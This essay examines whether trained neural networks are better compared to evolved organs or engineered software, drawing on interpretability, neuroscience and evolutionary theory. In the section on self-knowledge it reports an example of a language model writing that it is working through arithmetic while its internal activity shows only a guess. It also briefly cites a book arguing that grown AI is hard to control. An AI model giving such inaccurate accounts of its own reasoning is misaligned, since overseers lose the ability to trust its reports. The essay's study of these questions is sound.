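# Are Trained Neural Networks More Like Evolved Organs Than Engineered Software?

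## What it means to call a network grown, evolved or engineered

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple, connected elements. Engineers write a second program that repeatedly adjusts the network until its outputs are good enough, rather than specifying how the network should do its job. Many researchers therefore describe trained networks as grown rather than built, and liken them to plants, organs or whole animals.

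The comparison matters mostly for inspecting networks. A programmer who wants to know why software did something can read the code, whereas physiologists needed centuries to understand how the heart and kidney work and are still far from understanding the brain. If a trained network resembles an organ in the relevant ways, people who want to check it before relying on it should expect slow and partial results.

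### How a network comes to exist

Researchers call the elements units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the fixed rule. If a weight is near zero, one unit barely influences the next. A single unit can do very little, but a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, often has billions of weights, and what it can do depends on their values.

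The weights start out random. The training program shows the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output was. Calculus then gives the gradient, which tells the program how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

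where η is a step size that the engineers choose. Take a network with just one weight, 0.5. Given the input 2 it outputs 1, and the right answer is 3. If the loss is the squared error, it stands at (1 − 3)² = 4, and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight will help. With η at 0.1 the new weight is 1.3, the output becomes 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. A real training run does this to all the weights at once, for a vast number of examples.

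Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like a shower's temperature knob, that training turns a little after each mistake. A language model trains by predicting the next word in stretches of text. A later stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and uses human feedback to improve its answers.

People still specify a good deal of a network by hand. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists the architecture (how the units connect, usually some variant of a design called the Transformer), the broad type of data, and the training algorithm. Trott adds the objective, meaning what the loss measures, and the starting weights, though engineers may choose only a seed for the random number generator that produces those weights. The finished product is a modest amount of ordinary code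 plus an enormous table of numbers that nobody wrote, and arguments about whether networks resemble software are about that table.

### Five properties that need not go together

"Like an organ" can mean several things, and a system can be organ-like in one respect and software-like in another.

One question is a system's origin, meaning who or what determined its details. A programmer decided on each line of a hand-written program and can usually say why it is there. An organ has no author. Evolution kept the variants that left more offspring over many generations, and development then built the individual organ from an inherited genome. Training matches neither process very well. It resembles evolution in keeping whatever scores well, but it computes a direction of improvement for every weight, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. It resembles development in shaping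 one individual, but development starts from a genome and training starts from random numbers. "Evolved" and "grown" are therefore both loose descriptions, though they correctly imply that no person designed the network's inner workings.

Modularity is the degree to which a system's parts interact more within groups than between them. A related concept is functional decomposition, which divides a system into parts with separate roles that an investigator can understand largely one at a time. A system can have clear clusters but resist functional decomposition because nobody can say what any cluster is for. Modularity is a weak basis for the popular contrast between organs and software, because bodies have organs with distinct jobs and old software is notorious for lacking clean divisions.

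Another consideration is robustness to damage, or how much of the behaviour survives when a part is lost. Biologists distinguish two sources of robustness, redundancy and degeneracy. A boat with twin engines has redundancy, meaning several identical parts can do the same job, so it can keep going if one engine fails. A boat with sails and oars has degeneracy, meaning structurally different parts can do the same job. The difference matters when conditions change, because bad fuel stops both engines, while a calm that makes the sails useless leaves the oars working. Degeneracy also applies to whole systems, such as a sailing boat and a rowing boat that can both cross the same harbour. Both redundancy and degeneracy can mislead an investigator, who might disable one engine, see the boat carry on, and conclude that the engine did nothing.

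Access concerns what an investigator can read and change, and people often confuse it with understanding. James Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, separates the two in reply to a physicist's conference slide that called AI systems black boxes because no one fully understands them. A model is a black box to someone who uses it through a company's interface and sees only text going in and out, but someone who holds the weights can read its internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about how it works, yet nobody calls the worm a black box. Henry means this as reassurance, but the example also shows that having the complete wiring diagram of even a very small nervous system has not been enough to understand it.

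The last property is self-knowledge, or whether a system can report accurately on its own workings. A liver produces no such reports, and a hand-written program logs what its programmer told it to log, accurately if the programmer was careful. Language models produce fluent accounts of their own reasoning, but next-word training doesn't guarantee that those accounts are true. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who studies what happens inside networks, gives an example in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*. When a calculation is too hard for a model, it may write that it is working through the arithmetic while its internal activity shows only a guess from context.

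Software can be engineered and open to inspection without being modular. A thirty-year-old payroll program, for example, may be so tangled that a change to holiday pay breaks the tax calculation, even though people wrote every line and anyone with the files can read it.

### Who says that networks are grown

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability and a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the fullest set of biological parallels in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He had doubted that the link between artificial networks and brains was more than superficial, but changed his mind because his own investigations kept turning up things neuroscientists had already found. His latest example at the time came from CLIP, a network that handles both images and text, some of whose units mirrored a famous result in neuroscience. Similarly, Amodei describes units much like the human brain's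 "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, which supposedly respond to one particular person.

Olah then turns to anatomy. Later layers of a network have distinctive weight patterns, which he compares to tissues. Some components specialise in particular tasks, like brain regions or, at a stretch, organs. A polysemantic unit, which does several unrelated things, resembles a gene with several unrelated effects. Olah says people who look inside networks are "like early anatomists performing the first dissections", describing structure before anyone knows its organising principles.

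He hedges all of this heavily. He calls the text a rough note that he might not stand by on reflection, says that it leans towards work he took part in, and describes himself as a lay person in biology who relied on popular books. He also points to places where the parallel fails:

- Evolution found bodily symmetry by itself, while human designers built the corresponding repetition into image networks.
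- Biologists have good methods for finding recurring patterns in gene networks, but many of those methods assume sparse connections, and trained networks are dense by default.
- An interpretability researcher has all the weights, which no neuroscientist has for a brain.

The mapping also changes within the note. The weights are DNA in one passage and a body in another, and the whole model is first an organism and later an ecosystem in which features (the concepts a network picks out) compete like species. This inconsistency is harmless in a list of research ideas, but it makes the note weak support for any single claim that networks are organ-like.

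Amodei's essay borrows Olah's slogan that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei contrasts them with a video game, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it produced one word rather than another. He compares training to raising a plant or a bacterial colony. The grower chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant goes but not its exact shape. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) quotes a similar comparison from Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who asks how a tomato plant works if all you did was water it and weed around it.

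Amodei's claim is about the origin and predictability of networks, and little of it depends on biology. In a footnote, he lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and cellular automata (simple grid programs that generate complicated patterns). His claim would hold even if networks were nothing like organs in their modularity or their response to damage.

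He also doesn't think that grown things must stay opaque. He was willing to bet "strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models within five to ten years. Lindsey (2026) has since written, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, he writes, the team turned substantially towards work that could improve safety sooner, such as catching and explaining misbehaviour in current models. This change of priorities does not settle whether full decomposition is possible.

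In the O'Reilly interview, Ameisen focuses more on method. He says models are "almost grown" because their makers only show them tasks and let them improve, so the makers don't clearly understand how the resulting models work. His team studies models as a biologist would study a mouse, an approach few people would take to an ordinary program. The team watches which parts become active in which situations, then switches a part off and checks whether the behaviour stops.

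Yet when the interviewer suggests that interpretability might become something like a software debugger, Ameisen gladly accepts the comparison. A debugger shows the state of every variable in a running program, and his team wants to see the state of every unit in a network. The comparison doesn't extend to repair, because a programmer can correct a badly set variable, whereas a team that finds a fault in a network mostly has to retrain it on different examples. Ameisen compares this to doing neuroscience on a child and then changing the school curriculum. He can consistently compare networks to software when describing how to inspect them, and to biology when describing how they arise and are repaired.

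The claim that AI is grown is most important to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building superintelligent AI would most likely kill everyone. The second chapter and its online companion are both titled "Grown, Not Crafted". The companion grants that AIs are code running on computers but calls them "unlike traditional handcrafted software" and holds that they violate many assumptions people make about human inventions. IT Brief New Zealand paraphrases Yudkowsky as saying that people craft the technology that grows the AI, and that technology produces the intelligence. Interviewing Soares, Yascha Mounk picked out "grown rather than built" as a key premise of the book's case that AI is hard to control. That case also requires showing that makers who did not design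 the inner workings cannot inspect or correct them well enough, which does not follow from calling AI "grown".

### What the metaphor leaves out

Trott, who studies language models and has used a version of the growth metaphor himself, examines it carefully and is fairly sympathetic to it. He asks why people compare the models to growth when they also understand dark matter and anaesthesia less well than a toaster oven. He answers that growing, unlike dark matter, can be something people do, as when farmers grow plants, as well as something the plants do. The phrase therefore quickly conveys that people made ChatGPT, but without the control and understanding that usually come with making something.

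His reservation is that the phrase does not specify what is missing from our understanding, or why. He names two gaps. First, language models acquire abilities nobody explicitly trained them for, such as sensitivity to whether a sentence describes a plausible event. Researchers have hypotheses about which abilities to expect, but no thorough account. Second, researchers can say in general terms what the components of a Transformer do, and for a model with published weights they can state every multiplication exactly, but they cannot tell from either description which components produce which behaviour.

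Researchers have filled in some of the middle. One example is the induction circuit, a set of components that detects when a word has already appeared in the text and predicts that whatever followed it the first time will follow again. Researchers found it only by investigating networks after training, and Trott adds that even in the best case they generally can't be certain they have correctly identified what a circuit does.

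Instead of the plant, he offers a thought experiment in which engineers train a machine of cogs and levers to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then discover that it has also learned to drive. They can see every cog, but they don't know why it learned to drive or which cogs do the steering. This is arguably a better comparison than the plant because it shows more clearly that engineers can have full access to a mechanism and still understand it poorly.

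One reviewer of a manuscript of Trott's objected that researchers already know, more or less, how these models work. Trott thinks few in the field agree with the reviewer. The two gaps he describes are a reasonable reply, because researchers can know the training procedure and the arithmetic without knowing which parts do what.

Trott does not call the metaphor false, but he prefers a literal statement, roughly that engineers know what a model is trained to do and how it is trained, but not always why it ends up doing other things or how it does them. That seems right, and a reader's comment beneath his essay shows how the metaphor can mislead. The commenter reasons that nature grows complex things, that complex things are "inherently nonlinear and indeterministic", and that language models grow in this way too. But a network with fixed weights gives the same scores for the same input, apart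 from small rounding effects, and engineers deliberately add any randomness in its choice of words.

Calling a network grown can also suggest that it is tangled inside. Amodei reports that when his colleagues first looked inside language models, the vast majority of units were an incoherent mix of words and concepts. Many researchers came to treat such mixing as a basic fact about how networks learn. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes this, in what he calls a working hypothesis. The early image network InceptionV1 had almost no readable units in its last layer. He finds that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in the network's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, much of the tangle in that network came from its architecture, which people had designed by hand.

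## What theory predicts about designed, evolved and trained systems

People who expect trained networks to be tangled usually reason from how the networks came about. They argue that a system's origin determines its modularity, which in turn determines how well people can inspect it. The argument has two parts, one about designers and one about selection, and each depends on a rarely stated premise.

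### The argument from origin

Engineers can keep only a few things in mind at once, and a large project needs many engineers. So they split the problem into parts, agree on what the parts will pass to one another, and let each person work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. Anyone who studies the finished product later can use the same divisions to understand it, if the divisions survive. But Konrad Hinsen argues on his blog that neatly nested structure is uncommon in real software, and that today's development tools don't seem to support it.

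*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that developers need only design the training process. Nobody decides what each part of the network will do. Natural selection and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step, both favour whatever performs well, whether or not a person could understand it. Presumably only a small minority of the arrangements that work are understandable to people, so either process will most likely produce one that nobody can understand.

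That last step assumes that easily understood arrangements have no other advantage. They might perform better, or a blind process might reach them sooner. Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that evolution does reach them sooner.

### Two watchmakers

Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, studied systems whose subsystems have subsystems of their own. Cells form tissues, for example, and tissues form organs. He called such a system nearly decomposable if it is highly modular, with only weak links between subsystems.

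His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, where thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room settle at one temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to measure temperatures throughout the building. Someone studying one room can ignore the individual cubicles next door, which is why near-decomposability makes a system easier to understand.

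Simon saw nearly decomposable systems throughout nature, though he accepted that they are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems. He explained this with a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally complex watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he answers the phone he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

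Suppose that the chance of an interruption is p for each part added. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of n parts. The watchmaker must first get to n − 1 parts and then try to add one more, and with probability p he loses everything and starts again. So Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ, which gives

Eₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

With p at 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs roughly 1,170, because he has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself) at about 10.6 steps each. Tempus therefore takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated about 4,000 times, because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Hora does lose about five parts when the phone rings, but nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts, so the average is about 9.6 parts per attempt.

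Simon did not take the number seriously, and rightly, because it depends almost entirely on p. If the phone rings only once in 10,000 parts, Tempus needs about 1,050 steps and Hora about 1,110, so Hora's subassemblies make him slightly slower. Simon drew the more general lesson for biology that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms on the way, so the complex forms we see will mostly be those built from such intermediates.

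Training doesn't look much like the watchmaking in the parable, where parts arrive one at a time and an unfinished assembly is worthless. In training, all the weights are there from the start, each step begins where the last one ended, and a half-trained network keeps most of what it has learned. The equivalent of p, the chance of an interruption that destroys unfinished work, is therefore close to zero, and subassemblies bring no advantage at that value.

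Another of Simon's examples is closer to how networks are trained. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who guesses blindly will need about fifty billion billion tries. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. The gradient is a little like a click, since the training program uses it to determine which way to move every weight. The comparison is imperfect because a dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the other dials, while the best value of a weight depends on many other weights. The gradient is also reliable only for a small step. Still, a search with so much feedback can make progress without separable parts, so Simon's argument gives a good reason to expect modularity in organisms but a much weaker one to expect it in trained networks.

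A weaker version of his argument may carry over, because training does have intermediate stages. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, described one in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). In a model trained to fill in missing words, an internal structure appeared, and immediately afterwards the model improved quickly at some difficult points of grammar. But abilities that a network learns one after another need not end up in separate parts of it.

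Simon's explanation of why organisms are modular is also only one of many. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews several, and researchers have tested some of them by artificially evolving circuits and networks.

Simon also asked whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because the parts that aren't "elude our understanding and observation". He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth. The same doubt applies to trained networks, because the mechanisms researchers have found so far may be the ones that were easiest to find.

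### Fitting a complicated world

Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein of Princeton University came to a more pessimistic conclusion in their 2020 paper "Direct Fit to Nature". They explained in Medical Xpress' *A perspective on the study of artificial and biological neural networks* (2020) that scientists look for the underlying structure of the world, while neural networks learn a direct mapping from useful elements of the world to useful behaviour. To do this, a network needs a great many adjustable parameters and examples.

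A physicist can predict where a thrown ball will land using a short formula with a few constants, which also works for throws nobody has tried. Someone else could record a million throws and predict each new one by averaging the most similar throws in the records. This second method may do just as well within the recorded range, but the records contain no law of motion for an investigator to find. Hasson and his colleagues think that brains and artificial networks both work more like the second method, which they call "brute-force direct fitting" in a passage quoted by The Next Web (2020).

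They liken this mindless fitting to evolution, which also adapts organisms without any model of what it is adapting them to. The podcast notes for Brain Inspired's *BI 063 Uri Hasson* (2020) describe evolution as the same process, but much slower. They therefore think that neuroscientists' tightly controlled experiments, which probe a brain for simple and intuitive responses, may mislead.

If the direct-fit account is right, what a network has learned is hard to summarise, but the network could still be modular. It could store the million throws in clearly labelled groups, with overarm throws in one and underarm throws in another. The argument from origin depends on how a network arranges its knowledge, whereas direct fit describes only the kind of knowledge it holds.

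Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the same complicated world and suggest that people feel they understand something when they have a compact description of it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set would leave out rules that still matter a good deal.

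Recognising everyday objects is more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, which no one could work out from a general principle. A network that performs as well as a person has to store a great many such facts. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were not readable.

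The code that defines such a network and trains it, by contrast, can take fewer than 100 lines, so a short procedure can produce something that has no short description. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, people understand networks best through their architecture, objective and learning rule, and that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Simon had drawn a similar distinction between a blueprint, which describes a thing, and a recipe, which describes how to make it.

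This argument is partly persuasive, but an encyclopedia is also hard to compress, and anyone can look things up in it. Most of a network's knowledge may be irreducible even if its organisation is fairly simple. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this when they accept that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing finished networks. Their recommendation also has a practical limit. Someone can learn only so much from the training code about whether a particular network has a fault, because one recipe can produce many different networks. Saphra told Quanta that small events early in training can push a model in a direction from which it can't recover.

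In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging. They see complexity, rather than opacity, as the central obstacle, because researchers can record every weight and gradient throughout a training run. They expect the theory to resemble mechanics in physics and to predict mostly overall properties, such as how a network's performance changes with its size. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had warned against hoping to describe the brain the way physicists describe a gas, since gas atoms are interchangeable and brain cells are not. A theory of overall properties largely avoids that objection, but it won't explain what a particular unit does. Simon and his colleagues leave that work to interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning.

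Saphra instead uses the training process to check claims about the finished network. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, she compares researchers who look only at the end of training to people who explained animals before Darwin. A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never did anything. For example, some units in image networks respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers prevented such units from forming during training, the network performed better, even though the units look necessary. Studying intermediate stages has since become a research area, which *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) surveys. This research requires saved intermediate versions of a network, which Saphra says companies rarely share.

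### Circuits without tidy wiring

Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, asks how closely evolved and trained circuits resemble each other, and says the answer is mostly unknown. He begins with reservoir networks, whose units have fixed random connections, including loops. Such a network works something like a pond in which the ripples from several stones carry information about when each one landed.

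In one of Frank's simulations, 20 randomly connected units received a signal that combined three sine waves. He adjusted only the read-out, a formula that turns the units' current values into a forecast of the signal a short time ahead. The forecasts were good, although the formula used just seven of the units. Because the wiring was random, an investigator who traced it would find no reason for any particular connection.

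Frank suspects that the detailed wiring of biological circuits is often only weakly related to their function. Evolution might start with a random network that already works, and natural selection may then be too weak to simplify it. Chance is more likely to outweigh a slight disadvantage in small populations. He therefore expects the leanest circuits in bacteria, which have large populations and benefit from speed and economy, and the most excess wiring in multicellular organisms. If he is right, a human organ is a particularly bad place to look for tidy circuits, even though the organ as a whole has an obvious function.

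Frank's other main example is more encouraging. He trained a circuit with 12 adjustable parameters to predict whether a fluctuating signal would next go up or down. After 25,000 rounds of training, it came very close to the best achievable accuracy of about 80%. He found that one of its two memory units tracked the previous input and the other tracked how fast the signal had been changing. The circuit had learned that trends tend to continue. Frank then designed a biochemical circuit on the same principle, and he says he had not guessed the solution until he saw how the trained circuit worked.

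Gradient descent found a simple rule that a person could read, even though training didn't reward readability. The task had a simple answer and the circuit was too small to hold much else, so this result is no reason to expect a large language model to be equally clear. But it does count against the idea that training can only fit data by brute force.

Evolution also produces something like the interfaces that engineers agree on. Cells break down a wide range of nutrients into 12 common intermediate chemicals, then build most of their carbohydrates, nucleic acids and proteins from these. Frank calls this pattern an hourglass and also finds it in immune and nervous systems. A biologist can study how cells break down nutrients more or less separately from how they build new molecules, as Herbert Simon would have predicted.

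### Where evolution and gradient descent differ

Frank leaves open whether natural selection and other learning algorithms find different circuits. The most obvious difference, that evolution uses random mutations and gradient descent uses computed gradients, matters less than it seems. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that never computes a gradient. It adds a small random number to each weight and measures the resulting change in the loss, ΔU. It keeps the mutation if the loss has not risen, and otherwise keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strictly it rejects increases in the loss.

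Take the one-weight network from earlier, with its weight at 0.5 and its loss at 4. A mutation to 0.6 lowers the loss to 3.24 and always survives. A mutation to 0.4 raises the loss to 4.84 and survives only sometimes. On average the weight drifts upward, which is also where gradient descent would take it. Whitelam and colleagues prove that, for very small mutations, the weights of any network obey

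rate of change of the weights = −(βσ²/2) × gradient + random noise

where σ is the typical size of a mutation. Averaged over many runs the noise cancels, and what remains is ordinary gradient descent. If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the weights still drift downhill, but their average speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

The result requires only a single network, not a population. It is exact only for vanishingly small changes to a fixed set of weights, though Whitelam and colleagues found in simulations that the match can persist for somewhat larger changes. Evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent if members of a population interact or if mutations change the wiring, and biological evolution has both features.

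Populations matter partly because of the chance effects that Frank describes and partly because of sexual reproduction, which Olah notes in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* lets evolution combine genes from a whole pool in different ways. A gene has to work with many different sets of other genes, which plausibly favours genes that don't depend on one exact combination. A weight stays in one network, so it can depend on the precise values of all the other weights.

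Development is probably the biggest difference between evolved and trained systems. Evolution can only change a genome, which then has to build the whole body, so it cannot set the strength of each connection in a brain. Lillicrap and Kording say human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits of information, much of it redundant or non-coding, and about 20,000 genes. A network with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, more than 250 times as much. A genome that small has to reuse instructions, and Olah suggests that repeated body segments and symmetry help for this reason. Gradient descent sets every weight directly and doesn't have to reuse anything, except where designers built repetition into the architecture. Cells also signal mostly to their neighbours, which encourages compact organs, whereas a unit in a typical network can connect to every unit in the next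 layer.

Lillicrap and Kording prefer to compare the genome to a network's training code rather than its weights. In this mapping, the architecture and learning rule correspond to nature, and the weights to what an animal learns during its life. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) adds that the training code has an evolutionary history too, because researchers have kept the algorithms that did well on real-world problems from one generation of conferences to the next. On this mapping, a trained network is more like what an educated brain has learned than like an evolved kidney. That seems the better comparison, and it removes much of the reason to expect networks to divide into organs.

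### Units and genes with several effects

Theory predicts that a network with more things to represent than units to represent them can develop polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

Suppose a network has four units, A, B, C and D, and six features of the input would be useful to it. If each feature gets its own unit, the network can represent only four of them. But four units form six different pairs, so the network could represent each feature by switching on a pair. A later unit can detect the feature assigned to A and B by adding their values, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative total with zero. When only that feature is present, A and B are both 1 and the detector gives 1. The detector for A and C gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the one for C and D gets 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which it replaces with zero. The network can detect any of the six features this way when it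 appears alone, but each unit now responds to three unrelated features.

The scheme fails when two features appear together. If the feature that uses units A and B appears with the one that uses C and D, all four units are on and all six detectors respond. Whether sharing causes fewer errors than ignoring two features therefore depends on how rare the features are. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, sharing causes an error in about 0.15% of inputs, while ignoring two features causes an error in about 2%. If each occurs half the time, sharing fails on nearly nine inputs in ten and ignoring two features fails on three in four. Most things that a language model needs to recognise, such as a particular person or chemical, are absent from most texts. Training that only lowers the loss should therefore favour sharing, regardless of its effect on readability.

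This explanation is probably incomplete. The last layer of Cammarata's image network became readable without the network getting any larger, so a shortage of units can't have been the only cause of the mixing there.

Olah offers the parallel with pleiotropy, in which one gene has several effects, only as a suggestion that one field might learn from the other. The resemblance is real, since a limited set of genes has to build an entire human body. But a pleiotropic gene may do only one thing chemically. People with the inherited disease phenylketonuria, for example, lack a working version of an enzyme that breaks down a particular amino acid. Without treatment, the disease damages the brain and often lightens the skin and hair. The gene looks much simpler when described by its enzyme than when described by a list of these effects.

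Evolution and training may also differ in how easily they can change a part that does several jobs. A mutation that improves one effect of a gene may worsen another, and the damage remains until a further mutation repairs it. A gradient step adjusts every weight at once, so it can improve one job and offset some of the harm to others in the same step. Training may therefore put less pressure on a network to separate jobs that share a unit.

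Polysemantic units, like pleiotropic genes, can look simpler at another level of description. An investigator who studied the four units one at a time would find that each responded to three unrelated things, but studying them in pairs would reveal six clear signals. In a real network, the investigator would first have to discover which combinations of units to study, and there are vastly more than six.

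## Neuroscience methods tested on systems whose workings are known

Researchers who find a pattern inside a brain or a trained network usually have no known answer to check it against. One way to test their methods is to apply them to a system people already understand. Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied cell death, did this as a thought experiment in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it should play music. They sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time, or shoot at radios with metal particles and note which damage stops the sound. One researcher finds that the music depends on a long extendable object and names it the Most Important Component. Another shows that some radios play without it but need a graphite object instead, and the two camps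 argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which object matters. This work would let them replace a visibly burnt-out part, but it wouldn't help if several parts were out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks the same as a good one. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman would do better because engineers share a precise, quantitative language for circuits, and he wanted biologists to adopt one too.

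### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, actually carried out a similar experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's packaging, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. They used this to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulation, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

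The researchers could check their results against what computer science students learn about how a processor works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should lead an investigator towards this explanation.

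They started with the complete wiring diagram, which many neuroscientists would like to have for a brain. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type held stored values, two others mostly turned an "on" signal into "off" and the reverse, and another controlled how the registers used a shared data line. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, though a biologist might well have reported these groups as several new cell types. The sorting also revealed little about how the chip executes an instruction.

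Jonas and Kording next lesioned the chip by disabling one transistor at a time. They forced each transistor's input high, which left it stuck on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 transistors each stopped only one or two games, and nearly half of those stopped exactly one. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding binary digits, that isn't specific to any game, but the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of them Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors. Presumably one game needed a given operation before its first frame and another didn't, so testing a fourth game would have changed which transistors seemed specific to one game.

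The lesions could also make the chip seem more robust than it is. About 45 per cent of the transistors looked dispensable, but the test covered only the start of three games, and many of these transistors may matter for something else the chip does.

Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with something the animal sees. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording counted every switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. If a bright title screen and a dark playing field require different computations, any transistor that switches on more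 often during one of them will seem to track brightness.

They also looked for groups that switch together among 64 transistors during a tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, yet assuming that the transistors act independently "fails disastrously" at predicting how many will switch at once. Brains show the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination overall, and neuroscientists often hope this pattern will reveal how neurons interact.

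Ordinary logic can produce a dependence that doesn't show up in pairwise correlations. Suppose two switches are each on half the time, at random and independently, and a third is on whenever exactly one of the first two is on. No two of the three are correlated, yet any two determine the third. A circuit that adds two binary digits computes the last digit of the sum this way, so a search for correlated pairs could miss the adder.

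Brain scanners and many electrodes record the average activity of a region, so Jonas and Kording averaged the transistor switching over regions of the chip. The averages looked much like brain signals. Regions had their own rhythms, and the signal weakened at higher frequencies in roughly the way neuroscientists often take as a sign that a brain organises itself at the boundary between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about where information was going.

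They used the same averages to infer which regions influence which, with a technique called Granger causality. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves predictions of Y's future. The technique correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder influences the chip's status bits. But it also reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers. An investigator who didn't already know how the chip worked could not have told the correct findings from the mistakes.

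The last method took all 3,510 transistors together and described their activity using a few shared signals:

activity of transistor i at time t ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t)

Here h₁ to h₆ are signals that the method extracts from the data, and each w measures how closely a transistor follows one of them. Jonas and Kording compared the six signals with 25 that they knew to exist in the chip. Some matched the two phases of the clock that synchronizes the processor, and one matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These are real parts of the design, so this was arguably the most successful method. Even so, someone who knows that a chip has a clock still knows very little about what it computes. Jonas and Kording had also picked six signals by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and someone without the list of 25 would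 have struggled to label any of the six.

### What the failures establish

A small team designed the 6502 microprocessor over a few years, with distinct, named modules whose boundaries are known. Jonas and Kording could read or change anything in it, but the neuroscience methods they used missed most of how it works. Confusing results from similar methods on a trained network are therefore not evidence that the network is organ-like, or even that it lacks modules.

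The chip is also a clearer case than the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Nothing was missing for the chip, since its simulation was good enough to run the games.

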